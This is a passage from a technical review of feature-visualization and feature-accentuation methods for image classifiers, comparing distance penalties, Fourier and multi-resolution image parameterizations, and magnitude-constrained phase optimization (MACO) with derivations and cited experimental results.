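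VITAL's results are compatible with Hamblin and colleagues' advice because the two methods start from different images. An accentuation already has the iguana's shape, and an early-layer penalty is enough to keep it. VITAL starts from noise, so the optimization has to create the shapes. When Görgün and colleagues matched only the first layers of ResNet50, they got colours and textures without much structure. Deeper layers added shapes, along with more high-frequency noise, and using all the blocks together gave the best pictures.

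The sorting ignores position, and Görgün and colleagues blame it for lost local detail and unrealistic structure, for example in a Persian cat and a husky. The choice of references also matters. When they added 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.62% to 47.30%. A picture made this way shows what is typical of the reference set in the network's representation, which explains little about why one particular iguana raised the "terrapin" logit.

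### Moving away on purpose: Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani and colleagues reward distance instead of penalizing it. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, looks for images that are as far as possible from a reference image in a chosen layer while a unit later in the network keeps responding as before. The resulting images show which changes don't affect the unit's response. The method can also change the unit's response as much as possible while staying close to the reference. This second mode is closer to accentuation, but Tausani and colleagues used it only with pixel distance, and to silence units instead of exciting them.

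The method uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, to improve a population of 50 codes for up to 500 rounds. An image generator trained by Dosovitskiy and Brox turns each code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The algorithm prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on both goals at once, so it needs no λ. When looking for tolerated changes, it starts from random codes, even if the reference is a photograph. The silencing runs start from a synthetic image that already excites the unit strongly. The photographs in these experiments are references, not seed images whose pixels the program edits.

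Tausani and colleagues first measured distance in pixels, on 77 class units of a robust ResNet50. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the silencing images were an average distance of 72 from the reference, a typical difference of about 47 grey levels, and the unit's response fell by 111%, to below zero. The tolerated images were almost four times as far away, at an average distance of 271, which is more than the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, yet the response fell by only 34%. Pixel distance alone is evidently a poor guide to whether the network will respond similarly to two images.

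The layer determined what changed. Moving away in pixel space mostly altered brightness and contrast. Moving away in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and in a deep layer it altered the viewpoint or the number of objects. This suggests which changes most affect a distance measured at each depth, and it supports the idea that choosing a layer means choosing which kinds of change count as large.

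It doesn't translate directly into a method for accentuation, however. Hamblin and colleagues got hallucinations with a deep-layer penalty, even though such a penalty should discourage extra objects if deep layers react so strongly to them. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the network and the search method. The generator also restricts Stretch-and-Squeeze to fairly natural-looking images. Tausani and colleagues suspect that this is why their images lacked the high-frequency patterns that standard networks usually produce.

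They also tested whether people could recognize the tolerated images. Twenty-five participants saw each picture for 50 milliseconds and chose among 12 categories. Images from the robust network were easier to recognize overall, but became harder as the layer got deeper. For the standard network, images from the deep layer were the easiest, and those from the middle layer and pixel space did not differ significantly (p = 0.32).

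### Using the examined network as its own yardstick

The obvious worry about any latent distance is that it measures closeness with the network under examination. Adversarial examples exist because the changes that have large effects inside a network are not always the ones that look large to people. If an early layer has the same mismatch, an image could stay close to the photograph in that layer and still look wrong.

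This can certainly happen with other ways of encoding an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite work by Tatu and colleagues, who used adversarial noise to make any two images nearly identical in SIFT, a hand-designed image description. Mahendran and Vedaldi could set this case aside because such structured high-frequency noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Their reasoning doesn't apply to accentuation, because the optimizer may well produce such noise.

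VITAL's results include a clear case where measuring in a network's own features gave too favorable a result. For pictures made from DenseNet121, another convolutional classifier, FID measured on DenseNet121's own features was slightly better for DeepInversion (0.20) than for VITAL (0.27). On ResNet50's features, VITAL did better, with 79.40 against 93.26. CLIP recognized only 10.00% of the DeepInversion pictures, against 58.70% of VITAL's. These scores are for finished pictures, not penalties in an accentuation, but they show that pictures can be close to real images in the examined network's features even when another network rarely recognizes them.

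The most direct evidence on early layers comes from Berardino, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. For a given photograph, they computed the small changes that a model predicts people will notice most and least. If every activation has the same independent noise, these changes are the image patterns with the largest and smallest singular values of J. Comparing the predictions with people's sensitivity therefore tests whether the layer amplifies the changes people notice.

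Early layers of VGG16, a classifier related to the VGG11 that Hamblin and colleagues used, matched people better than later layers did, and better than a four-stage network trained on human ratings of image quality. This supports penalizing an early layer instead of a late one. But simple models of early vision, which Berardino and colleagues had trained on the same quality ratings, matched people substantially better than any combination of VGG16's layers. These models include local gain control, which reduces a response when there is strong activity nearby.

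Good average agreement with people isn't enough, either. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) describes a set of models from this line of work that fitted the human quality ratings equally well. But the most and least noticeable changes differed quite a lot from model to model, and people's judgements of their severity varied substantially. An optimizer can find changes that a measure misses, so a penalty that ranks everyday blur and compression correctly might still allow odd changes to the image.

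So the worry is justified for late layers and only partly answered for early ones. Early layers keep most of the photograph's detail and roughly match people's sensitivity to faint patterns, which is probably why the penalty works as well as it does. Hamblin and colleagues compared layers of the examined network with one another and with pixels, but they don't report a run that measured distance with a different network or a model of human vision. Such a run would show how much their clean backgrounds depend on the examined network's own early layers.

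Hamblin and colleagues count it as an advantage that everything in the picture comes from the network under study, without help from a generator or robust network. A penalty taken from another model might produce a better-looking iguana, but some of the improvement would then reflect that model.

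## Optimizing in Fourier, decorrelated and multi-resolution coordinates

The choice of coordinates changes the path that gradient ascent takes but, unlike a distance penalty, doesn't change the objective or which image scores best. The path matters because researchers usually stop a run after a hundred or a few hundred steps, long before it converges. The image they publish therefore depends on which changes gradient ascent makes quickly in those coordinates.

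Fourier, decorrelated and multi-resolution coordinates slow down changes to the image that tend to look like noise, but don't prevent them. A toy image with only two numbers, a and b, shows how. If the response has a gradient of 1 for each, a step size of 0.1 raises both by 0.1. If the program instead stores b as u, where b = u/10, the gradient for u is only 0.1, because changing u has a tenth of the effect. The same step size then raises u by 0.01, and therefore b by 0.001. The factor of ten applies twice, once in the gradient and once in converting u back to b, so b moves a hundred times more slowly than a, although it can still reach any value.

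### Weighted Fourier coefficients

In the appendix where they compare coordinates, Hamblin and colleagues write the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

As in the accentuation loss, z holds the Fourier coefficients and F⁻¹ turns them into an image. The fixed weights w are new. They are larger at low frequencies, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Hamblin and colleagues don't give a formula for w. A common choice is w = 1/k, where k is the frequency in cycles per image width. (The literature calls this 1/f weighting, but f already stands for the response here.)

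As long as no weight is zero, every image has its own z, so the weights rule nothing out. To start from a photograph x₀, the program reverses the formula:

z₀ = F(x₀)/w.

With w = 1/k, a wave of frequency 64 and magnitude 0.5 gets a coefficient of size 32, and so does a wave of frequency 1 and magnitude 32. This is roughly how magnitudes fall off in natural images, so a photograph's z₀ has entries of broadly similar size at all frequencies. The average brightness has frequency zero, where 1/k is infinite, and needs a finite weight of its own. (The main text of *Feature Accentuation* prints the starting point as F⁻¹(x₀), apparently a slip for the forward transform, and leaves out w.)

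Some programs also squash the result to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. If they use the logistic function, they have to apply its inverse, ln(x/(1 − x)), to the photograph before the Fourier transform. The inverse gives 0 for mid-grey, about 4.6 for a pixel at 0.99 and infinity for pure white, so the program must first move the whitest and blackest pixel values slightly away from 1 and 0. Without these steps, the run would start from a different picture, and the distance penalty would at first be correcting that encoding error.

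### How the weights filter each step

Let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, and F(g) its Fourier coefficients. Apart from constants that depend on how the transform is scaled, a plain gradient step works as follows.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is w ⊙ F(g).
2. The step adds η w ⊙ F(g) to z.
3. Turning z back into an image multiplies by w again, so the image changes by

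Δx = η F⁻¹(w² ⊙ F(g)).

Each frequency of the pixel gradient is multiplied by w². With w = 1/k, frequency 1 keeps its full strength and frequency 64 keeps 1/4,096 of its own.

If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to Δx = ηg, which is the pixel step, so the Fourier transform alone changes nothing under plain gradient ascent. Any suppression of high frequencies has to come from the weights, or from an optimizer that treats each coefficient separately. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* instead credits the transform itself, saying that describing the image as the inverse Fourier transform of the optimized numbers "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts".

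Hamblin and colleagues used Adam, which is an optimizer of that kind. It divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradient. On the first step the gradient and the estimate cancel, so every coordinate moves by η regardless of its gradient's size. This division removes the first w but not the second, which comes from turning z back into an image, so the early change at each frequency is roughly proportional to w.

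The table shows how many times more frequency 1 changes than frequency 64. For the plain step, this assumes that the pixel gradient is equally strong at both frequencies.

| Weight | Plain gradient step | Early Adam step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/√k | 64 | 8 |
| 1/k | 4,096 | 64 |
| 1/k² | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |

The strength of the weighting is therefore a separate setting. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) controls it with a parameter α, and larger values suppress high frequencies more strongly, which gives smoother pictures. The paper optimizes Fourier coefficients to picture the hidden class behind an attack on a classifier, because optimizing pixels often produced high-frequency patterns that were hard to interpret.

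Adam's early steps also discard the relative sizes of the gradients, because they depend only on the signs. With w = 1/k, a plain gradient step favors frequency 1 over frequency 64 by a factor of 4,096 if their gradients are equal, and by about 410 if the gradient at frequency 64 is ten times as strong. An early Adam step favors frequency 1 by a factor of 64 in both cases. A coefficient that hardly affects the feature therefore moves as far at first as one that affects it strongly. Later steps correct some of this, since a coordinate whose gradient keeps changing sign makes little progress.

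With w = 1/k and Adam, the magnitudes of the first changes fall as 1/k for any feature. Natural images have roughly the same fall-off, which may help the changes blend in with the photograph. But the fall-off in the changes is not evidence about the network, because it comes from the choice of w.

### Filtering the gradient directly

A program can apply the same kind of filter without changing coordinates. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, did so for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, optimizing the generator's compressed representation instead of pixels. At each step they took the Fourier transform of the gradient, divided each coefficient by its frequency, and transformed the result back. For a plain step, this is equivalent to using weights of 1/√k. They point out that the filter changes the direction of each step without moving the local maxima.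 This follows from the derivation above, since a zero gradient multiplied by any weights is still zero.

They compared filtered and unfiltered runs on six channels of one layer. By eye, the filter gave a better picture for four of them, with cleaner leaves and clearer hills, for example. One channel was a draw, and for the other the unfiltered picture was better because the filtered one looked washed out and had lost colour detail. They kept the filter in their final settings.

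Their starting image mattered more. Each run began from an image the generator had produced while they artificially amplified the target feature. When they started from random noise instead, all twelve features in that comparison ended as noise. The seeds were generated images, not photographs, and the test covers one layer of one model, but it suggests that a seed image contributes something a frequency filter can't replace.

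### Whitening and colour decorrelation

Hamblin and colleagues take the weighted coordinates from two articles that helped make them standard in this field, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah, 2018). *Feature Visualization* describes the aim as decorrelating, or whitening, the image. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels have similar values, and the red, green and blue values at one pixel are also similar. Whitened coordinates describe the same image with numbers that are uncorrelated and vary by similar amounts across natural images.

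Let Σ be the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how strongly each pair of values varies together. Choose a matrix C with CCᵀ = Σ, and write the image as x = Cu. By the argument used for the Fourier weights, a plain gradient step in u changes the image by

Δx = η CCᵀg = ηΣg.

The step therefore favours whatever varies most in natural images. For correlations between pixels, the Fourier transform simplifies finding C. If natural images have similar statistics wherever the camera points, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, and only their variances need to be matched. These variances fall with frequency k roughly as 1/k², so the appropriate weight is the square root, w = 1/k.

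Decorrelating the colour channels takes a separate 3 by 3 matrix. In an invented example, red, green and blue each have a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.9. A change that brightens all three equally has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, while a change of hue that keeps their sum fixed has a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In decorrelated colours, a plain gradient step therefore weights the brightness change 28 times as heavily as the hue change, and an early Adam step weights it √28, or about 5.3, times as heavily.

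Ordinary RGB coordinates have no such preference. A gradient that pushes red up and green down at one pixel, and does the reverse at the next, produces coloured speckle of a kind that photographs rarely contain. Decorrelation should slow this, but it also slows colour changes that the feature depends on. If a network recognizes a species of iguana by its green skin, the green will appear later than a change in shading would.

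The 2017 article left open whether these coordinates only speed up the ascent or also lead it to different peaks. They can do both. The peaks are the same in any coordinates, but when there are many of them, two routes from the same photograph can end on different ones. Hamblin and colleagues describe this as modifying the basins of attraction, the regions from which a run climbs to each peak.

### Pixels against Fourier coefficients on InceptionV1

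Hamblin and colleagues compared coordinate systems by accentuating the same photographs in each on InceptionV1. In pixel coordinates, the optimization tended towards adversarial noise. In weighted Fourier coordinates, it produced visible, meaningful changes. MACO's phase-only optimization also produced meaningful changes. They therefore recommended Fourier coordinates for most uses.

They picked the best-looking of six λ values separately for each set of coordinates because, as they note, the effect of λ depends on the coordinates. This makes the result more informative. Even with a distance penalty always active, none of the six values gave an image in pixel coordinates that could compete with those from the other coordinates, so the penalty alone did not prevent the noise on this network.

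But the comparison doesn't show which part of the Fourier method helped. Hamblin and colleagues don't report a run with Fourier coefficients and equal weights, which would separate the effect of w from the effect of letting Adam rescale frequencies instead of pixels. They also don't mention choosing the step size separately for each set of coordinates. Their usual setting is η = 0.05. Applied directly to pixel values between 0 and 1, it would make the first Adam step move every pixel by nearly 13 grey levels, in the direction set by the sign of its gradient. This would produce strong speckle wherever the signs alternate from pixel to pixel. A smaller step might have made the pixel version look better, but it probably wouldn't have changed the ranking, because plain ascent in pixels has also produced noise in many other studies.

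A few images can be persuasive evidence of the difference between noise and visible change because that difference is large. They would be a poor basis for ranking Fourier coordinates against MACO, since Hamblin and colleagues describe only a slight difference between the two.

### Sums of coarse and fine images

A more recent approach needs no Fourier transform. In Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, the image is a sum of small and large pictures, all stretched to the same size:

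x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

P₁ is a single coloured pixel, P₂ is a picture of 2 by 2 pixels, and so on up to 224 by 224. The program adjusts all of them at once, and the tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the sum includes every size, it has about 11.3 million adjustable numbers for an image with 150,528 values. The coordinates are redundant, since the finest component could represent any image on its own.

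The redundancy slows down the noise. In a row of four grey pixels, for example, each pixel can be the sum of its own value, a value shared by its half of the row, and a value shared by all four. The table shows how far, in units of η, one plain gradient step moves each pixel for a given pattern of ups and downs in the gradient.

| Gradient pattern | Own values | Half-row values | Whole-row value | Total movement |
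|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| + + − − | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| + − + − | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value shared by all four pixels receives the sum of their gradients. In the first row this sum is 4, so the shared value moves by 4 and adds that much to every pixel's change. When the signs alternate, the gradients within each half cancel, and only the pixels' own values change. The finest pattern therefore changes seven times more slowly than the uniform one. Adam would reduce this difference, since it would move each value with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, making the totals 3, 2 and 1. Fort and Whitaker used plain stochastic gradient descent, which keeps the full effect.

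The same reasoning gives an approximate filter for the full method, which the two researchers don't derive. A component of r by r pixels can carry waves up to about r/2 cycles per image width, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. The component multiplies the gradient for slower waves by about (224/r)², the number of image pixels that share each of its values. Adding this up over all components that can carry frequency k gives a factor roughly proportional to 1/k, with a steeper fall near the finest scales. The factor is about 190 times larger at frequency 1 than at frequency 64. Real resizing methods don't cut off so sharply, so this is only a guide.

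To make pictures from text, Fort and Whitaker maximized the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of a description, which amounts to raising a feature's response divided by the overall size of the activations. They compared three pictures. Optimizing pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding random transformations and using several CLIP models at once gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the multi-resolution components as well gave a natural-looking picture. The comparison between the last two is the most useful because the coordinates were the main thing that changed.

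They also measured the power spectrum (squared magnitude) of a generated image. It fell as about 1/k², a slope of −2 on a logarithmic plot, as in natural images. They say this demonstrates that the components guide the optimization towards images that make sense to people, but the slope may reflect the components' filter more than the network. If the gradient were white noise, equally strong at all frequencies, one plain step through these components would produce magnitudes that fall as roughly 1/k, and so a power spectrum with a slope near −2. A phase-scrambled photograph also has a natural slope, even though it is unrecognizable, so the pictures themselves are much better evidence for the claim.

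In another experiment, they started from a photograph and optimized towards new descriptions. The road surface changed, a volcano appeared in the background, or the scene turned to winter, while the layout remained coherent. This is closer to accentuation, but the goal is different. The volcano was added because the prompt described it, whereas in an accentuation it would be a hallucination, because nothing in the seed image resembled one. The multi-resolution components don't prevent such hallucinations, since they can make an added object look more natural but not more relevant to the photograph.

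### Adding the components to a base image

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, a newer kind of network that processes images and text together. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the activations it produces in a chosen layer, subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, and looked for an image whose activations in that layer pointed in the same direction.

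They kept a base image fixed and optimized only what the program added to it:

x = x_base + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

They used a uniform grey base of 448 by 448 pixels and 23 components, with sides ranging from 8 to 448 pixels in steps of 20. By the same rough count, frequency 1 moves about 58 times as fast as frequency 64, mostly because of the 8 by 8 component.

This form would suit a photograph well, because if all the components start at zero, the first image is exactly the base, with no need to encode it. However, the pixels would no longer be guaranteed to stay valid. Changing a grey of 0.5 by up to 0.5 in either direction always gives a valid pixel, but the same change could take a bright pixel from 0.9 to 1.4, so the program would have to clip the result or change the formula. Wybitul and colleagues used only the grey base.

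They tested more than 100 concepts in seven layers and asked GPT-5, a separate model, what the pictures showed. When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons from the first layer. Without that hint, it reliably recognized only animals, at about 45% in the same layer. Almost no pictures of famous people or nationalities were recognizable. In layers 15 and 20, recognition collapsed in nearly every category. Recognition of animals, the only category they tested on another model, InternVL 3 8B, did not collapse there, so the coordinates can't fully explain the collapse.

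Wybitul and colleagues use multi-resolution components because, they say, unconstrained pixel optimization can find patterns that are peculiar to one model and that other models fail to recognize. But they report no pixel run of their own, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of the components. Their results show that the complete method, including random shifts and noise, can produce recognizable content on a recent model. The visual comparison by Fort and Whitaker is still better evidence of what the components contribute.

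Recognition by another model is also a weaker standard than looking natural. Many of the pictures that GPT-5 identified would not be easy for people to recognize, and some contained the concept's name written out instead of a picture of it. A preference for low frequencies does little to prevent written words, because they don't depend on fine noise and can satisfy the objective as well as an object can.

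Wybitul and colleagues also raise the opposite concern, that their restrictions may sometimes be too strong and hide real content that doesn't fit them. The washed-out channel in Stable Diffusion may be a small example. For accentuation, the risk is greatest with features that respond to fine texture. If a neuron detects the grain of an iguana's scales, coordinates that delay high frequencies will delay that grain, and a run of 100 steps may exaggerate some broader shape instead.

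### Why high frequencies can still build up

The coordinates don't move the peaks, so they protect the image only if the optimization stops in time. With the simplified pixel penalty λ‖x − x₀‖² and a linear response, the best change is g/(2λ) in any coordinates, including all its noise. The coordinates affect only how fast the optimization approaches it. The table shows what fraction of its final size the change has reached at each frequency, using plain steps with w = 1/k and a step size chosen so that 2λη = 0.01.

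| Frequency | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 79% | 100% |
| 64 | 0.02% | 2.4% | 91% |

In pixel coordinates, every frequency would have reached 63% after 100 steps. With the weights, the image looks smooth after 100 steps and would look much like the pixel result after a million. Accentuation runs are much shorter than that, but Adam reduces the delay because its early steps slow frequency 64 by a factor of 64 instead of 4,096.

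An image also has far more high-frequency coefficients than low-frequency ones, with about a thousand times as many between 32 and 64 cycles per width as between 1 and 2. An early Adam step with w = 1/k gives each coefficient in the higher band about a thousandth of the energy it gives each one in the lower band, so both bands gain about the same total energy. The high-frequency energy could be enough to matter, since even very faint changes can be adversarial.

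Penalizing distance in z, with a term λ‖z − z₀‖², makes the preference for low frequencies permanent. In the linear case, the best change is then w² ⊙ F(g)/(2λ) at each frequency, so high frequencies stay small however long the run continues. With w = 1/k, this penalty is nearly the same as one on squared differences between neighbouring pixels of the change, and like that penalty it would suppress the edges of a real object along with speckle. Hamblin and colleagues instead penalize distance in the network's activations, so their frequency weights affect only the path the optimization takes.

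In practice, good coordinates alone have not been enough. Fort and Whitaker found that neither their components nor their random shifts and noise were sufficient on their own. In the VITAL comparison, CLIP recognized few of the pictures from Fourier runs without a seed photograph. The smooth adversarial examples in *SmoothFool* contain little high-frequency noise, so a filter that favours low frequencies would let much of the adversarial change through.

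Weighted coordinates are still a sensible default for a short run from a photograph, where they add little computation and make broad, visible changes appear first. They do not limit how strong any frequency can eventually become. Such a limit requires constraining the magnitudes themselves, which MACO does by fixing them.

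## Keeping the photograph's magnitude spectrum and changing only its phase

Magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO) fixes the strength of every frequency in advance, so the optimizer can change only the phase, which is the position of each wave's crests. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for pictures that start from noise, and *Feature Accentuation* later tried it on photographs. MACO did better than ordinary Fourier coordinates on most tests when starting from noise, but slightly worse when starting from a photograph.

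### Fixed magnitudes, free phases

A program can store a Fourier coefficient as a + ib or in polar form as re^(iφ). The coefficient 3 + 4i, for example, has a magnitude of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. Ordinary Fourier optimization could move it to 6 + 8i, which doubles the wave's contrast and leaves its crests in place. MACO can move it only to numbers with a magnitude of 5, such as 4 + 3i or 5i.

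The full objective is

φ* = argmax over φ of E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))))],

where E is the average over random transformations τ. The finished picture is F⁻¹(r e^(iφ*)). In the original method, r holds the average magnitude of each frequency over a large collection of photographs such as ImageNet. A program needs to compute it only once and can then use it for every picture. Fel and colleagues point out that this halves the number of values to optimize and makes both the penalty weight λ and the frequency weights unnecessary.

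Removing the weights doesn't remove the preference for low frequencies, because the magnitude r has the same effect. At each frequency, a plain gradient step on the phase drops the part of the pixel gradient that would change the coefficient's magnitude and multiplies the rest by r². Since r falls roughly as 1/k in natural images, low frequencies change first, as they do with weights of 1/k.

### Why optimize phase?

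The main argument for MACO comes from human perception. Oppenheim and Lim (1981) report in *The Importance of Phase in Signals* that many important features of a signal often survive when only its phase is kept. Their best-known demonstration, as described in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026), combined one picture's magnitudes with another's phases, and the result was recognizable as the picture that supplied the phases. An image with an iguana's phases and a school bus's magnitudes should therefore look like an iguana, though a degraded one.

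Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) had earlier offered a partial explanation. Dividing each coefficient by its magnitude produces a phase-only image. Because magnitudes are usually largest at low frequencies, this division emphasizes high frequencies and therefore edges. Oppenheim and colleagues cautioned that the operation is highly nonlinear and that the details of a particular magnitude spectrum could affect or even obliterate important features. Magnitude can therefore still matter even when phase carries most of what people recognize.

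Under some conditions, either the phase or the magnitude of the spectrum is enough to determine the whole signal. *Signal Reconstruction from Phase or Magnitude* (Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim, 1980) gives such conditions for each. MACO's transform has only as many frequencies as the image has pixels, so the same magnitudes fit a huge number of images, and MACO can still optimize the phase. Any choice of phases gives a valid image, as long as the paired coefficients of each wave get opposite phases.

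Fel and colleagues cite five works for their statement that human recognition depends on phase and not on magnitude. But the title of one of them, a 2004 article by Guyader and colleagues, describes rapid scene categorization as "an amplitude-based process", where amplitude means magnitude. Both findings can be right, because the mix of frequencies and orientations might be enough to tell a coast from a city at a glance, while finding the iguana on a branch would still require the phases.

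A network may also use magnitude differently from people. Yıldırım cites Chen and colleagues (2021), who found that convolutional networks depend on magnitude more than people do. Yıldırım also swapped phases between 2,488 pairs of photographs from different classes, using two small networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. When the phases were swapped in the pixels, the networks predicted the class of the photograph that supplied the phase only about 14% of the time, compared with about 75% when the phases were swapped in their hidden layers. So these networks rely mainly on phase in their own activations, whereas MACO adjusts the phase of the pixels.

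The pixel swap is a harsh test because the magnitudes come from a different object, but it still weakens the argument from human perception. If a feature responds partly to the strength of certain frequencies, phase-only optimization can't increase that strength.

Fel and colleagues had another reason to fix the magnitudes. They made ten Fourier visualizations for each of the 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer and found that the average spectrum had much more energy at high frequencies than that of the average ImageNet photograph. They did not see this in the older networks LeNet and VGG. They suspect that the usual frequency weights stop working in very deep models, where high frequencies eventually come through anyway. This is plausible because the weights only delay high frequencies. Fixing the magnitudes prevents the excess by construction.

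### Results from noise

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with Fourier and pixel optimization on two transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and a convolutional network, ResNetV2. For each network and method they made 500 pictures, each of which maximized the logit of one ImageNet class. They used three scores:

- Plausibility is the distance between a picture and real photographs of its class, measured on a network's intermediate activations. Lower is better.
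- FID is the measure used in the VITAL comparison, computed here on Inception v3. Lower is again better.
- Transfer accuracy is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class. They used six classifiers, and the table gives the average of the six results. They did not report this score for pixel optimization.

| Network | Method | Plausibility | FID | Average transfer accuracy |
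|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.68 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1815 | 250.25 | 40% |
| FlexiViT | Pixels | 1866 | 247.12 | – |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| ViT | Pixels | 1920 | 268.59 | – |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.66 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1837 | 318.15 | 38% |
| ResNetV2 | Pixels | 1933 | 346.41 | – |

MACO scored best in every comparison, but its lead varied by measure. On ResNetV2, its FID was less than 2% better than the Fourier result, while its transfer accuracy was more than twice as high.

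The methods differed in their random transformations as well as their magnitudes. The Fourier and pixel runs used ten kinds of transformation from an existing library, while MACO used only uniform noise and crops that covered a quarter of the image on average. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the magnitudes, and some of MACO's lead may come from its crops.

An ablation on FlexiViT helps clarify what the fixed magnitudes contribute. Fel and colleagues removed MACO's other components one after another and also recorded the strength of the class logit. One component is a transparency mask. Each backward pass computes the pixel gradient before it reaches the phases. MACO averages these pixel gradients over the run and makes the regions with small average gradients transparent.

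| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, crops and noise | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO with crops and noise | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO with noise | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO alone | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier alone | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without transformations, MACO had slightly better plausibility than Fourier coordinates and slightly worse FID, so fixing the magnitudes did little by itself on this network. MACO had a clear advantage only with crops and noise, which improved its pictures more than they improved the Fourier ones. Fel and colleagues also note that the more plausible pictures generally had weaker logits.

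The MACO paper concludes that the mask has no significant effect on the scores. But removing it worsened plausibility by 46 points, not much less than the 55-point gap between unmasked MACO and Fourier with transformations. The plausibility scores also differ greatly from those in the main comparison, where MACO scored 1473 on the same network. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so scores can only be safely compared within each table.

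The researchers also ran a study with people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square hiding a different part, and chose the copy that would excite a given class logit more. One group got MACO pictures of the class as a guide, another got MACO pictures with the mask, a third got Fourier pictures, and a control group got no guide. Each participant answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes on VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT. Of the 191 people recruited, they excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174 for analysis.

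Without the mask, MACO pictures raised the odds of a correct answer to about 2.5 times those of the control group, which saw no pictures, and 1.9 times those of the Fourier group. With the mask, the ratios were about 2.0 and 1.5. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the Fourier group did not differ significantly from the control group.

The study is good evidence that people can learn something from MACO's class pictures about which parts of a photograph matter to a network. It is weaker evidence that MACO helps most on deep networks. ViT was the hardest of the three networks for participants to predict, and letting each method's effect vary by network did not improve the statistical model's fit after accounting for the added complexity. The questions also covered only class logits, so the study doesn't show whether MACO helps with neurons inside a network.

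Another group, Görgün and colleagues, later compared MACO with Fourier coordinates on five networks for the VITAL paper, and their results were less favorable to MACO. CLIP recognized a larger share of the MACO pictures than of the Fourier pictures on all five, but never more than 18%. MACO's FID was better on only two, ResNet50 and ViT-L-16. DenseNet121 itself assigned 9.20% of its MACO pictures to the intended class, compared with 15.53% of its Fourier pictures.

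The ResNet results are hard to reconcile. In the original paper, each of the six other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures made from ResNetV2. In the VITAL comparison, ResNet50 recognized only 29.43% of the pictures made from it. The networks are related but not identical, and the pictures were 512 pixels across in the original paper and 224 in the VITAL comparison, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap. MACO's lead over Fourier coordinates from noise is fairly consistent, but the absolute quality of its pictures seems to depend heavily on the network and the settings.

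### Starting from a photograph

An accentuation can't use the ImageNet average. If a program kept the iguana photograph's phases and replaced its magnitudes with average ones, the run would start from a visibly different picture. Hamblin and colleagues therefore took r from the seed image itself:

r = |F(x₀)|.

The optimization also started from the seed photograph's own phases, so the first image was exactly the photograph. Because the magnitude spectrum is fixed to that of the seed, the constraint differs for each photograph. A misty landscape has to stay as smooth overall as it was, and a close-up of gravel has to stay as rough.

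In the InceptionV1 comparison, MACO changed the photograph in meaningful ways, but Hamblin and colleagues found the results slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier ones. They believe MACO is "over-constrained" in this setting.

This was a judgement by eye from a few examples, with no scores for the difference and no explanation of how the extra constraint would cause noise. The mathematics of fixed magnitudes suggests an explanation.

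### What fixed magnitudes rule out

By Parseval's theorem, the energy of an image with N pixels is

Σ x² = (1/N) Σ r²,

with one sum over all pixels and the other over all frequencies. MACO fixes every r, so the total energy can't change. The average brightness can't change either, because the zero frequency has no wave to shift. Together, these two facts fix the standard deviation of the pixel values, which is a measure of the picture's overall contrast.

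The same limit applies at each frequency. If a neuron responds to the fine stripes on the iguana's tail, an optimizer using Fourier coordinates can deepen them. In MACO, it can do so only by reducing contrast at those frequencies elsewhere in the picture, such as in the leaves. This seriously restricts a method meant to exaggerate what is already there.

The constraint also determines how far a change of phase moves the image. If the phase at one frequency turns by an angle θ, its coefficient moves a distance of 2r sin(θ/2). For the whole image,

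‖x − x₀‖² = (1/N) Σ 4r² sin²(θ/2).

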